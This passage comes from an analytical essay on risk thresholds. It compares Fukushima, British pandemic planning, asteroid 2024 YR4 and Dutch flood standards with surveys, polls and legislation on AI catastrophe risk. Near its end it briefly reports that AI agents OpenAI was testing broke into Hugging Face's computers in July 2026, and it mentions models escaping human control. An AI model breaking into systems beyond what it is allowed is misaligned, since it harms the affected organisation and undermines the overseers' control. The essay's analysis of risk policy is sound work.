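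Cost also seems to have mattered. When an accepted industry method gave a wave of 5.7 metres in 2002, TEPCO raised some of its pump equipment, which was cheap, but it asked for more research when the new figure implied an expensive wall. The Japanese government later put the cost of the disaster at about ¥21.5 trillion. A 1 in 500 yearly chance of a loss that large gives an expected loss of ¥43 billion a year, so the wall could have paid for itself within a few years. If only one such earthquake in ten would have produced a wave high enough to flood the plant, the wall would have taken ten times as long to pay for itself. These calculations use a damage figure that nobody had in 2008 and assume the wall would have worked. The Supreme Court doubted in 2022 that it would have, because the real earthquake was much larger than the one in TEPCO's calculation.

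Unlike TEPCO, the owner of the Tokai No. 2 plant, farther down the coast, raised the wall protecting its seawater pumps after the local prefecture published new tsunami estimates in 2007. Work was almost complete when the tsunami arrived. Water came through the unfinished part and disabled one of the three emergency generators, but the other two kept running. This shows that a nuclear company could act on a tsunami estimate before the science was settled. It doesn't prove that Tokai's managers were more cautious than TEPCO's, because their wall was a much smaller job than the one TEPCO had considered.

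### Britain's plan for an influenza pandemic

Before 2020, Britain's government regarded a pandemic as a real possibility. Its National Risk Register of 2015 put the chance of an influenza pandemic in the next five years at between 1 in 20 and 1 in 2, and said that up to 750,000 people could die. The government had an influenza strategy, a stockpile of antiviral drugs and a programme of exercises. The pandemic that came in 2020 was caused by a coronavirus instead, and it killed more than 200,000 people in Britain.

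The UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded in its first report (2024) that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Officials had planned for a single scenario, severe influenza, and assumed it would inevitably spread. They therefore prepared to treat the sick and bury the dead, and gave little thought to stopping transmission through mass testing, contact tracing or quarantine.

British planners had a separate scenario for a new infectious disease, but in the 2017 risk register they expected only several thousand people to fall ill and up to 100 to die. Yet the SARS outbreak of 2003 had shown that a new coronavirus could spread between countries. In February 2016 health officials had also held an exercise, called Alice, about an outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus. Participants discussed quarantine, contact tracing and protective equipment, but the government did not rebuild its pandemic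 plans around what they had learned.

The Department of Health led planning for pandemics, and the Cabinet Office ran the national risk assessment. The inquiry found that successive health secretaries had not updated the 2011 influenza strategy, and that ministers didn't hear a wide enough range of scientific opinion or challenge the advice they received. It blamed groupthink among the advisers. There was too little disagreement in Whitehall, whereas geologists disagreed about the tsunami estimate, which is why courts could argue about it.

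Competing demands also explain some of the inaction. In October 2016 the government held a larger exercise, Cygnus, which showed that its plans could not cope with a severe influenza pandemic. By June 2020 it had completed only 8 of the 22 resulting recommendations. Officials had moved staff from pandemic work to preparations for a no-deal exit from the European Union, which had a scheduled date.

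So Britain did not apply a threshold to pandemics in general, but its planners came closer to using one when they chose which kinds to prepare for. They gave one scenario nearly all their attention and planned as if no other kind of deadly pandemic could happen. It is easier to dismiss the other kinds when planners consider each virus separately, just as a household can dismiss many small dangers one by one.

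Inquiries investigate only disasters that happened. TEPCO and the British government must also have received warnings of disasters that never happened, and nobody has counted how many of those warnings they were right to dismiss. The two cases therefore show how organisations can neglect a known risk, but they can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

### An asteroid with a 3% chance of hitting Earth

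In January 2025, governments reacted promptly to a probability of about 1% that an asteroid would hit Earth. A telescope in Chile had discovered the asteroid, 2024 YR4, a month earlier, and astronomers calculated that it might hit on December 22, 2032. The asteroid was big enough to damage a city but not to threaten civilisation. NASA first estimated that it was 40 to 90 metres across and later narrowed this to 53 to 67 metres.

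Asteroid specialists had already agreed what to do in such a case. Observatories and space agencies share their findings through the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), which must issue a formal notice when the chance of an impact passes 1%. A second group, the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group, would recommend ways to deflect an asteroid. According to IFLScience's *Global Planetary Defense Protocols Now Active Following Potentially Hazardous Asteroid Discovery*, the two groups are activated when an asteroid is larger than 50 metres and has a more than 1% chance of hitting Earth within 50 years.

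On January 29, IAWN sent its notice, *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4 on 22 December 2032* (2025), to the chair of the planning group and the United Nations office for outer space. The notice gave the probability of impact as 1.3% and described the strip at risk, from the eastern Pacific across northern South America and the Atlantic to Africa and beyond. NASA's rules also required NASA to notify other American agencies responsible for planetary defence.

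After that, the agencies mostly kept watching. IFLScience's *An Inside Look at How Humanity Is Dealing With the Threat* reported that the planning group held a preliminary meeting in Vienna but did not fully activate. According to the minutes of IAWN's *20th Meeting of the Steering Committee*, the warning network decided to send another notice if the probability rose above 10%, the agreed level for planning on the ground, or an all-clear if it fell below 1%.

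In February the estimate climbed to 3.1%, a record for an asteroid of that size. Two days later it was 0.28%, according to Astronomy's *Asteroid 2024 YR4’s odds of hitting Earth in 2032*. By February 23 it had fallen to 0.004%, and IAWN (2025) announced that the asteroid had no significant chance of hitting Earth in the next century. Astronomers kept tracking it because it might still hit the Moon. IAWN's *2024 YR4* reported in March 2026 that observations from the James Webb Space Telescope had ruled that out too.

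The estimate could climb to 3.1% even if the earlier estimates were careful. Detlef Koschny, who chaired the planning group, told Scientific American early in the climb that the probability usually rises as the uncertainty shrinks, until the Earth falls outside the area where the asteroid might go. Suppose astronomers know only that the asteroid will cross somewhere along a line 100 Earth widths long, with every point equally likely. The chance of an impact is 1%. If new observations shorten the line to 32 Earth widths and the Earth is still on it, the chance rises to about 3.1%.

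Suppose the next observations will shorten the line of possible positions from 32 Earth widths to 10. There is a 10 in 32 chance, or 31%, that the Earth will still be on the line, and the probability of impact will then rise to 10%. Otherwise it will drop to zero. Someone who believes the 3.1% figure should therefore expect it to drop to zero soon, while accepting a fair chance that it will rise to 10%. That is a good reason to spend money on telescopes before spacecraft or evacuation plans.

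Koschny also said that "for now I would not be worried". If officials had notified other governments only when they felt worried, they might never have sent the January notice.

### Dutch dikes and the 10,000-year flood

The Netherlands protects itself against floods far rarer than a 1-in-100-year flood. For the most heavily populated part of the coast, it adopted a standard requiring sea defences to withstand a water level with a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring in any year. The standard for less populated coastal areas was 1 in 4,000. Anyone with a personal threshold of 2%, or even 0.1%, would have regarded such floods as impossible.

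These standards nevertheless began with a focusing event, a disastrous flood. Johan van Veen, an engineer at the national water authority, had warned since the 1930s that many dikes were too low, but the government did little to raise them. On the night of January 31, 1953, a North Sea storm broke through the dikes in the southwest and killed 1,836 people. Within weeks the government appointed the Delta Commission to work out how to prevent another such flood, and the resulting policy has lasted.

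The commission asked the mathematician David van Dantzig how high the dikes should be. In *Economic Decision Problems for Flood Prevention* (1956), he treated this as a choice between paying for higher dikes and paying for floods. In a simplified form of his model, raising the dikes by H metres costs k per metre, and the yearly probability of a flood falls exponentially with height:

p(H) = p₀ × e^(−αH).

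If a flood does damage V and the interest rate is δ, all the floods that may ever happen have a present cost of p(H) × V / δ. The total cost is then

C(H) = kH + p(H) × V / δ.

It is lowest when one more metre would cost exactly as much as the flood damage it would prevent. Setting the derivative of C to zero gives the best flood probability:

p = kδ / (αV).

With invented figures of €500 million per metre for the dikes, €50 billion for a flood, 3% interest and α = 3, the answer is 1 in 10,000. If the area behind the dike doubles in value, the answer falls to 1 in 20,000, whereas a felt threshold, p*, would stay the same. The commission recommended a less strict standard for central Holland than his own calculations supported.

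The Dutch parliament has put flood standards into law, and they remain in force though most people no longer remember the 1953 flood. Since 2017 each stretch of the main dikes has had its own standard, ranging from 1 in 300 to 1 in 100,000 a year. By 2050 the government wants nobody who lives behind these dikes to have more than a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of dying in a flood.

Setting a standard didn't guarantee that it would be met, though. Residents along the rivers, where there had been no disaster like the one on the coast, objected to losing houses and scenery to bigger dikes. In 1977 a commission relaxed the river standard from 1 in 3,000 to 1 in 1,250, but many projects still fell behind schedule. In 1995 high water forced about 250,000 people to leave their homes, and the government quickly sped up the work. In 2011 a national assessment found that about a third of the country's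 main flood defences still did not meet their standards.

### Felt and written thresholds

The asteroid rule is also a threshold. The network had to send a formal notice about an asteroid with a 1.3% chance of hitting Earth, but not about one with a 0.9% chance. Specialists chose the number in advance, wrote it down and attached a specific action to it. A homeowner's felt threshold, by contrast, can shift with her mood, the wording of the risk or the price of doing something about it, and nobody else can check whether she has crossed it. TEPCO's managers had no rule for responding to the alarming number they received, so they could see what the wall would cost before deciding how much proof they needed.

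A written threshold works only if people accept the measurement behind it. Three centres, one at NASA and two in Europe, calculated the asteroid's impact probability from the same shared observations and reached the same general conclusion. A government that disliked the answer would have had trouble finding a credible alternative. Dutch engineers had long records of water levels, although they had to extrapolate from them to estimate a once-in-10,000-years flood. At Fukushima, however, experts disagreed about how large a tsunami was plausible.

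Somebody also has to be responsible for acting. The warning network knew it had to send the notice and to whom, and Dutch law names the authorities that must maintain each dike. By contrast, the Covid-19 Inquiry found that Britain had spread responsibility for emergencies across a maze of committees and agencies. It recommended a single ministerial committee, an independent statutory body to check preparations, and a national pandemic exercise at least every three years.

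It helped that the first step in the asteroid plan cost almost nothing. The notice committed governments to more observation, and serious planning on the ground would have begun only at 10%. TEPCO saw itself as choosing between a wall and further study, although it could have moved some backup generators to higher ground or made rooms watertight during the study. The Dutch dikes were very expensive from the start, which may be why it took a disaster to get them built. A cheap first step probably matters most before people have seen a disaster, when they have little reason to accept a large bill.

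Written rules can also require people to ignore a risk. In 1983 the US Supreme Court upheld a Nuclear Regulatory Commission rule that required licensing boards to assume that permanently stored nuclear waste would release nothing into the environment. The commission acknowledged some uncertainty but considered it too small to affect reactor licensing decisions. Setting a risk to zero in a published rule at least lets critics see the assumption and challenge it in court, as they did in this case.

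The asteroid rule would be hard to apply to AI catastrophe. More telescope observations settled the asteroid's path within weeks, but no shared calculation would resolve the disagreement between forecasters who put the risk from AI at 1% and those who put it at 20%. If a rule took effect at a 1% chance of catastrophe, governments would argue about whose estimate to use. Any workable threshold in AI legislation would therefore probably have to depend on something inspectors can measure, such as what a system does in a test.

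## What people believe about AI catastrophe and which policies they support

The risk of an AI catastrophe can fall below someone's threshold of concern, p*, only if they think its probability is small. Surveys have measured how likely AI researchers and the public think such a catastrophe is, and how many people want governments to slow or regulate AI. It is harder to tell whether people's views on policy depend on how likely they think a catastrophe is.

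### Where "a few percent" comes from

In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, and it reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). One question asked for the probability that progress in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that 1,321 people answered it. Their median answer was 5%, which made headlines. The mean was 16.2%, because some researchers gave very high numbers.

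The question had no deadline, so a researcher who expected the danger in 300 years could still count it in full. It also covered more than extinction, so machines taking permanent control could count even if everyone survived.

AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. The Hungarian news site behind Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives the new figures, and Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart, who worked on the 2023 survey, give the earlier range for the last row:

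| | 2023 | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 5% | 10% |
| Mean | 16.2% | 18.3% |
| Share giving at least 10% | 38% to 51%, depending on the wording | 51%, all wordings combined |

The median doubled, but the mean rose by only about two percentage points. Many researchers probably gave round numbers such as 5% or 10%, so a small change of opinion could move the median from one to the other.

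The typical researcher's estimate is therefore now higher than "a few percent", although many researchers still give a number like that. Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of the answers in the 2024 survey were 1% or lower and a quarter were 25% or higher. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) notes that answers in 2023 ranged from 0% to 100%. An official who ignores risks below 2% could dismiss this one or be alarmed by it, depending on which researcher they asked.

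Some researchers object to the questions themselves. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 survey and declined to take part. He told Scientific American, for its article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many questions took the viewpoint of people who already believed in the danger. Some asked researchers to assume that someone would eventually build a machine better than humans at every task, which not all researchers expect. He also doubted that most respondents had analysed the risk carefully. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it, because the survey never specified how AI might cause extinction. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replied that it was worth finding out whether most AI researchers considered existential risk a concern.

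AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations for the 2024 survey, and about 10% of recipients replied. The results will be too high if researchers who found the subject silly ignored the invitation. However, AI Impacts thinks the survey under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, who now publish less, and some of these researchers give high estimates. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. If the risk is the same every year, 10% over a decade is about 1% a year, the threshold for putting a house in an American flood zone.

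Small differences in wording can also change the answers greatly. In the 2024 survey, researchers gave an even chance that by 2042 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. When AI Impacts asked instead when machines could automate every occupation, the date was 2098. Since the forecasts differed by 56 years between two such similar questions, a change from 5% to 10% in experts' estimate of catastrophe may not mean much.

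In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which tracks the accuracy of predictions about AI, surveyed experts, experienced forecasters and members of the public using a different definition of catastrophe, in which AI kills at least 10% of the world's population. This definition would include an engineered plague that left seven billion people alive, but not a takeover that killed no one. A Bloomberg article, published in Greek by Insider.gr, treats the institute's surveys as the best available attempt to estimate the risk. It concludes that AI probably won't kill everyone but that the odds are worryingly high.

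### What the public estimates

In June 2023 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked 2,407 American adults for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The most common answer was about 1%, the median was 15% and the mean was 26%. About 13% said exactly zero.

These answers loosely resemble the bimodal response in the insurance experiments, where some people offered nothing for protection and others offered far too much. Participants in those experiments could all know that the chance of a loss was 1% and still disagree about what protection was worth, whereas the Americans in this survey disagreed about the probability itself, and nobody knows who was right. The answers were also heavily skewed, which can happen without two separate groups. Some of the people who gave high numbers may just have meant "I don't know".

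Taken literally, the median answer of 15% is far above a 1% or 2% threshold, but spread evenly over 77 years it is only about 0.2% a year.

People also answer differently when they choose words instead of numbers. Rethink Priorities reports that about 66% of Americans chose "not at all likely" for extinction from AI in its previous survey, in April 2023. That survey covered the next 10 and 50 years instead of the period to 2100, which explains some of the gap between 66% and the 13% who later said zero. Many people who would call extinction "not at all likely" would probably also name a small positive number if asked for one. Dutch homeowners may have done something similar when they offered a few euros for flood insurance they would never have thought of buying.

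### "Likely", "high risk" and "concerned"

Most polls about AI catastrophe don't ask for a number at all. In the autumn of 2026 SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) drew attention to a Yahoo News/YouGov poll from October 2025, in which 53% of 1,770 American adults said AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity. A Politico poll from September 2026, which Common Dreams reports, found that 63% saw a "certain" to "moderate" risk of AI wiping out human society. Rethink Priorities had found much lower figures in April 2023:

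| Poll | What people thought | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | Extinction from AI within 10 years is at least "moderately likely" | 9% |
| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | Extinction from AI within 50 years is at least "moderately likely" | 22% |
| YouGov, spring 2023 | Extinction from AI, with no time limit, is "somewhat" or "very" likely | 44% |
| Yahoo News/YouGov, October 2025 | AI is "somewhat" or "very" likely to destroy humanity | 53% |
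| Politico, September 2026 | There is a "moderate" to "certain" risk of AI wiping out human society | 63% |

The polls with results of 9% and 44% took place within weeks of each other, so the table is not evidence of a steady rise in fear. The biggest difference between the two polls is probably the time limit. YouGov's respondents could count a disaster in the distant future.

People use the word "risk" for both how likely an event is and how bad it would be. Someone who thinks AI has a 2% chance of causing extinction might reasonably call this a moderate or even high risk because so much is at stake, but wouldn't call it "somewhat likely". A majority that sees a moderate risk could therefore include many people who think a catastrophe is improbable.

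The word "concerned" is even vaguer. In spring 2023, YouGov found that 18% of Americans were very concerned about AI ending the human race and 28% were somewhat concerned. Rethink Priorities points out that these people might have meant that it was probable, that it would be terrible, or that they felt anxious about it. It therefore asked separately how much people worried about AI in their daily lives, and 72% said only a little or not at all. Some of those who told YouGov they were concerned probably rarely thought about the subject.

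Experts' answers can seem contradictory for the same reason. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with experience in AI, mostly academics. 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that such risks were generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. Someone can consistently think that a 2% risk deserves attention and that people who say 50% are exaggerating. The survey also found that 42% agreed that highly capable AI was too far away to be worth worrying about, which is closer to a threshold but concerns time more than probability.

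The threshold formula uses only the probability a person perceives, and a percentage is the only one of these measures that comes close to that. Words like "high risk" may predict votes better because they also express some of the feeling that makes people act.

### Whether support depends on the probability

Many people support regulating AI or slowing its development. In the June 2023 survey, 59% of Americans agreed and 26% disagreed with a statement from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In April, 51% supported a pause on some AI research and 25% opposed it, while 70% wanted a federal agency to regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Politico's 2026 poll found 48% in favour of pausing the development of more advanced models and 31% in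 favour of continuing. *Will AI harm humans?*, a CBS News report on a September 2026 poll of 2,051 adults, says that most Americans want to slow AI down but very few want to stop it completely. Most also think the United States has to develop AI faster than China.

If people used the threshold heuristic, those who put the probability above their p* would support these policies and the rest wouldn't care. Researchers could look for this pattern by comparing each person's estimate with their answers on policy, and Rethink Priorities did something like this in April 2023. People who thought extinction within 50 years was more likely were also more likely to support a pause, as were people who worried more or expected more harm from AI. The link between expecting extinction and supporting a federal regulator was weaker and not robust. Many people may want a regulator because of jobs, privacy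 or fake videos, so the probability of extinction hardly affects their support.

In the 2024 survey of AI researchers, 51% gave a catastrophe at least a 10% chance, while 72% wanted more research on AI safety. If the people who answered the two questions were similar, at least 21% of researchers put the probability below 10% and still wanted more safety research. Few researchers, then, seem to need a double-digit probability before they support a measure as undemanding as more research. But only 34% said they would be most optimistic about the next five years if AI development slowed down, and just as many preferred a faster pace. So at least a third of those who gave 10% or more didn't choose the slower pace. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a later survey favoured slowing or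 stopping the most advanced AI development.

Researchers who gave high probabilities of catastrophe but didn't want a slowdown may have thought that a slowdown would not help, or that they would lose too much from it. They could hold either view and still take a 10% risk seriously.

Kestin and Soares polled the audience at a Harvard talk in March 2026, before and after Soares argued that advanced AI would probably kill everyone. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns on this danger, and the audience had chosen to come. Of the 89 people who answered both times, 29 raised their estimate of the risk and 6 lowered it. The median answer moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. The share who agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%, and the share who strongly agreed rose from 73% to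 85%.

The talk could have changed both the probability estimates and the support, so the higher estimates may not have caused the stronger support. The audience heard arguments, stories and a confident speaker, as well as numbers. Support was also so high at the start that it could hardly rise. People didn't need a high estimate to agree with the statement. Before the talk, 57% of the audience put the risk at 40% or more and 93% agreed with the statement, so at least 36% agreed while giving a lower number.

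To test directly whether the stated probability of an AI catastrophe affects support for mitigation, researchers could tell one group that experts put the chance at 0.1%, tell other groups 1%, 5% or 20%, and then ask everyone about the same policy. If people shared a threshold, support would jump between two of the numbers. If they neglected probability, support would be about the same in every group. None of the surveys described here included such a test.

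Even this experiment could mislead if it asked only whether people supported a policy. In a comment on Hanania's article, a reader argued that a 2% chance of extinction and a 17% chance call for very similar policies, because both are far too high. Someone who reasoned by expected value could agree, because even at 2% the expected loss would justify almost any policy in an opinion poll. She would say yes to every question, just like someone who ignored probability. To tell them apart, the researchers would have to ask how much each person would give up, for example in higher taxes or delays to new medicines.

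### Dividing a budget among extinction risks

In *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, a Princeton team (Elga, Zhu and Griffiths, 2025) varied the probability of extinction in an experiment that did not mention AI. They asked Americans to imagine running an organisation that reduces existential risks and dividing $100 million among projects against three independent disasters. Participants saw how likely each disaster was and how far spending the whole budget on it would reduce that probability. Their task was to minimise the chance that any of the three occurred.

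The mathematics differs from that of ordinary insurance, because humanity has to get through every disaster. If sᵢ is the chance of avoiding disaster i with no spending, vᵢ the amount spent on it and aᵢ the increase in that chance per dollar, the overall chance of survival is a product:

S = (s₁ + a₁v₁) × (s₂ + a₂v₂) × (s₃ + a₃v₃).

When the chance of surviving every disaster is the product of the chances of avoiding each one, a dollar does more good on a disaster that humanity is less likely to avoid. Suppose humanity has a 40% chance of avoiding one disaster and a 70% chance of avoiding another, and the whole budget would add 20 percentage points to either chance. Spending it all on the first gives a 42% chance of surviving both (0.6 × 0.7), an even split gives 40%, and spending it all on the second gives 36%. Elga and colleagues prove that money should go first to the disaster with the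 lowest "complacency", their term for the ratio sᵢ/aᵢ, where sᵢ is the chance of avoiding the disaster and aᵢ is the amount the whole budget would add to that chance.

The 2,072 participants included in the analysis correctly gave more money to disasters where it would reduce the risk more, but they spread the budget too evenly and gave too little to the most likely disasters. Elga and colleagues fitted a simple rule to the choices in the first experiment and to the best possible choices. By this measure, people responded to how much money would help about four fifths as strongly as they should have, and to the probability of survival only about a quarter as strongly. In a second experiment, participants saw the chances of avoiding each disaster instead of the chances of it happening, and one version also gave the factor by which the budget would multiply the chance of survival. Neither change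 improved people's decisions.

This is some evidence against a threshold. Someone who ignored unlikely disasters would spend nothing on them and too much on the likely ones, whereas these participants tended to make the opposite mistake. But they had to spend the money, so the experiment can't show whether they would have chosen to raise it. The computer also drew the probabilities from about 1% to 99%, and few of them would have been as low as 1% or 2%.

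The mistake would also do little harm with risks of a few percent. Suppose humanity has a 90% chance of avoiding one disaster and a 97% chance of avoiding another, and the budget can add two points to either. Raising the 90% gives an 89.2% chance of surviving both, and raising the 97% gives 89.1%. At these odds, it matters far more whether people can tell which projects work. Elga and colleagues note that their participants were ordinary people, and that someone should repeat the study with policymakers.

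### How bad extinction seems

People might also do little about extinction because they don't find it especially bad. Schubert, Caviola and Faber studied this in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), using samples of the British and American public and Oxford students. In a first group of 183 Americans, 78% said human extinction would be bad. On average, they rated how strongly they felt it needed to be prevented at 6.0 on a scale from 1 to 7. They also tended to think the government should prioritize funding to reduce the risk over areas such as education and health care, averaging 5.4 on a scale where 4 meant equal importance.

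These people strongly supported prevention without being told any probability, which suggests that people can endorse it simply because the outcome is bad. But they did not have to accept cuts to other services, such as hospitals, to pay for it, and no elected government spends more on preventing extinction than on health.

Schubert and colleagues then borrowed a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit. It compares three futures: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people and one that kills everyone. Participants who ranked them in that order chose which gap was bigger, the one between no catastrophe and 80% dead or the one between 80% and 100%. Parfit thought it was the gap between 80% and 100%, because survivors could rebuild civilisation and have descendants for millions of years. Most participants disagreed:

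| What participants read | British public choosing the 80%–100% gap | American public choosing the 80%–100% gap |
|---|---|---|
| The three outcomes only | 23% | 19% |
| A reminder to consider the long-term future | 50% | 39% |
| A promise that survivors would have a very long, very good future | 77% | 67% |

People seem to judge extinction mainly by the deaths of people alive at the time, so they consider it a much smaller loss than Parfit would. But this can't explain why someone would do nothing about AI, because the death of everyone alive would already be an enormous loss.

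Reminding people about future generations makes the loss seem larger, but that shouldn't persuade someone who puts the probability below her threshold, p*. Campaigners who stress how much humanity could lose may therefore persuade mainly people who already think a catastrophe is possible.

### Extinction compared with more familiar harms

Some campaigners think that talking about extinction doesn't work. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 short messages about AI, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Each person saw four messages at a time and picked the most and least compelling, and did this 15 times. The researchers wanted to find which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a politician.

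Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk had the lowest average score. They came last or second to last in most demographic groups, but ranked fourth of the six themes among people aged 18 to 24.

The threshold heuristic could explain this, since many people already think AI will affect jobs and far fewer expect it to kill everyone soon. Trippenbach and colleagues instead argue that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate how fast exponential growth can be and struggle to care about dangers unlike anything in their own lives. The study can't separate these explanations, because it varied the subject of the message but not the probability. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than those about extinction, although a major attack is also unlikely in any one year. That fits the availability heuristic, since people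 can picture Hiroshima.

The method ranks messages against each other, so one theme had to come last even if all of them worked. The test also didn't measure actions such as signing a petition. The results are useful for choosing between slogans, but they can't show that warnings about extinction have no effect. The test took place before the alarming AI incidents of 2026. Campaign and policy organisations wrote the paper, which recommends building public pressure through everyday worries about AI.

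### From buying insurance to supporting a policy

Insurance costs money, but supporting a safety law in a poll is free, so even someone who thinks the risk is close to zero loses nothing by saying yes. This pushes support for AI policy well above what insurance take-up would suggest. Rethink Priorities itself warned that people who agree with a statement about extinction may not support the specific policies needed to act on it.

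People who never think about extinction may also support an AI law for other reasons. A rule that makes companies test their models might protect their jobs or their children, whereas earthquake insurance is worth nothing to someone who doesn't expect an earthquake. Support for such a law is therefore a poor measure of whether people take a small probability of catastrophe seriously.

But a pause could also delay medical discoveries, which many Americans in the CBS poll expected from AI, or let China get ahead, whereas an insurance buyer gives up only her premium. These drawbacks are probably one reason more people support regulation than a pause, and so few want to stop AI completely.

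The probability of an AI catastrophe is also far more ambiguous than the odds in most insurance experiments. In the laboratory, ambiguity made people pay more for protection, so it could increase support for preventive policies. But Baron and colleagues found that people gave a risk higher priority when they believed that experts understood it. The public can see that AI researchers' estimates range from 0% to 100%, and may conclude that nobody understands the risk. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether people notice the researchers' alarm or their disagreement.

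Extinction is more frightening than a flooded basement, so fear should increase support for policies to prevent it and make that support depend less on probability, as it did for Sunstein's students who read about cancer. But this requires people to feel afraid, and in June 2023, 68% of Americans worried about AI "only a little bit" or less in their daily lives. Someone who calmly tells a pollster that extinction is 15% likely may behave more like the unworried participants in the insurance experiments than we would expect from her estimate.

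Taking political action is more like buying insurance than answering a poll question is, because it demands more of people. But one citizen who writes to her senator, like one homeowner who campaigns for a levee, changes the danger very little, so participation should be lower than insurance take-up. In the October 2025 poll, 85% of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful, and they could keep using chatbots without dismissing the danger from AI.

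Voting takes less effort than campaigning, but a voter has to weigh AI against every other issue. In June 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues' organisation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries, including the United States and Britain. Respondents ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment. So a politician who reads that 48% of Americans favour a pause doesn't know how many of them would change their vote over it.

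## Whether estimates or incidents have moved AI policy

Politicians began passing AI laws while voters still gave the subject little priority. One explanation is that experts' estimates of the danger were enough to make politicians act. Another is that governments waited for a vivid incident, just as Congress waited to act on oil spills until the Exxon Valdez ran aground. The dates of the main laws and incidents help test both explanations. If governments waited for a vivid incident, we would expect few AI laws before July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of another company, Hugging Face.

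### After the 2023 warning

The Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction risk from AI in May 2023, signed by hundreds of researchers and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. That October, President Biden ordered companies to give the government safety test results for their most powerful models. In November, Britain hosted a summit at Bletchley Park, where more than two dozen countries agreed that AI could do serious, "even catastrophic", harm.

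These steps came quickly, but they are weak evidence that estimates prompted action, because the statement gave no probability. OpenAI had also released ChatGPT six months earlier, which wasn't a disaster but gave officials a vivid, first-hand example of what AI could do.

The steps didn't lead to lasting federal rules either. The Bletchley declaration wasn't binding, and President Trump rescinded Biden's order soon after returning to office, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026). A bipartisan Senate group recommended in 2024 that the country spend at least $32 billion over three years on developing and safeguarding AI. In November 2026, Senator John Hickenlooper, a Democrat, was still complaining of "a perception that we haven't done anything".

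### Laws that came before the break-in

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, mainly to make AI safe and fair in uses such as screening job applicants. Negotiators later added duties for the developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. The law's preamble bases these duties on risks that include major accidents, help with making weapons, and models that escape human control. The Act came into force in August 2024, and its duties apply in stages.

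The EU AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, which is close to expected loss. But nobody has to estimate the probability of a catastrophe before the Act's strictest duties apply. The Act presumes that these duties apply to any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations.

In California, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. He agreed with its author, state senator Scott Wiener, that the state couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting, but objected that the bill singled out models by their size and cost and ignored how people would use them. He then asked a group of academics for advice, and in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) advised the state to consider predictions and simulations as well as harms that had already happened. They acknowledged that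 experts disagreed about the probability of severe harm, but thought California needed to develop rules anyway.

Newsom signed Wiener's next bill, SB 53, in September 2025. It requires large AI developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The definition gives no numerical threshold for probability. The legislature cited dangers including hacking, biological attacks and loss of control.

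New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027. She said it built on California's law, SB 53, while the federal government was failing to protect the public. Illinois followed with SB 315, which became law on July 6, 2026, five days before the attack on Hugging Face began. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) describes the New York and Illinois laws as replicating SB 53, so the three states' laws don't count as independent decisions.

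These laws contradict the claim that governments act only after a disaster, but they don't show that anyone acted because of an estimate such as 5%. Lawmakers argued that a catastrophe was possible and would be terrible, and the state laws mainly required companies to provide information. This fits the search-cost theory, because a company with hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue can publish a safety plan and report incidents at little cost. Like the asteroid network's first notice, such requirements are much easier to agree on than stopping a project.

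Even inexpensive measures could fail. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, proposed a similar law in 2026, and a House committee approved it without dissent. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the White House then wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed", and the bill did not pass the Senate. The Trump administration also wanted to stop states from regulating AI in general. In July 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a 10-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court.

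### The break-in at Hugging Face

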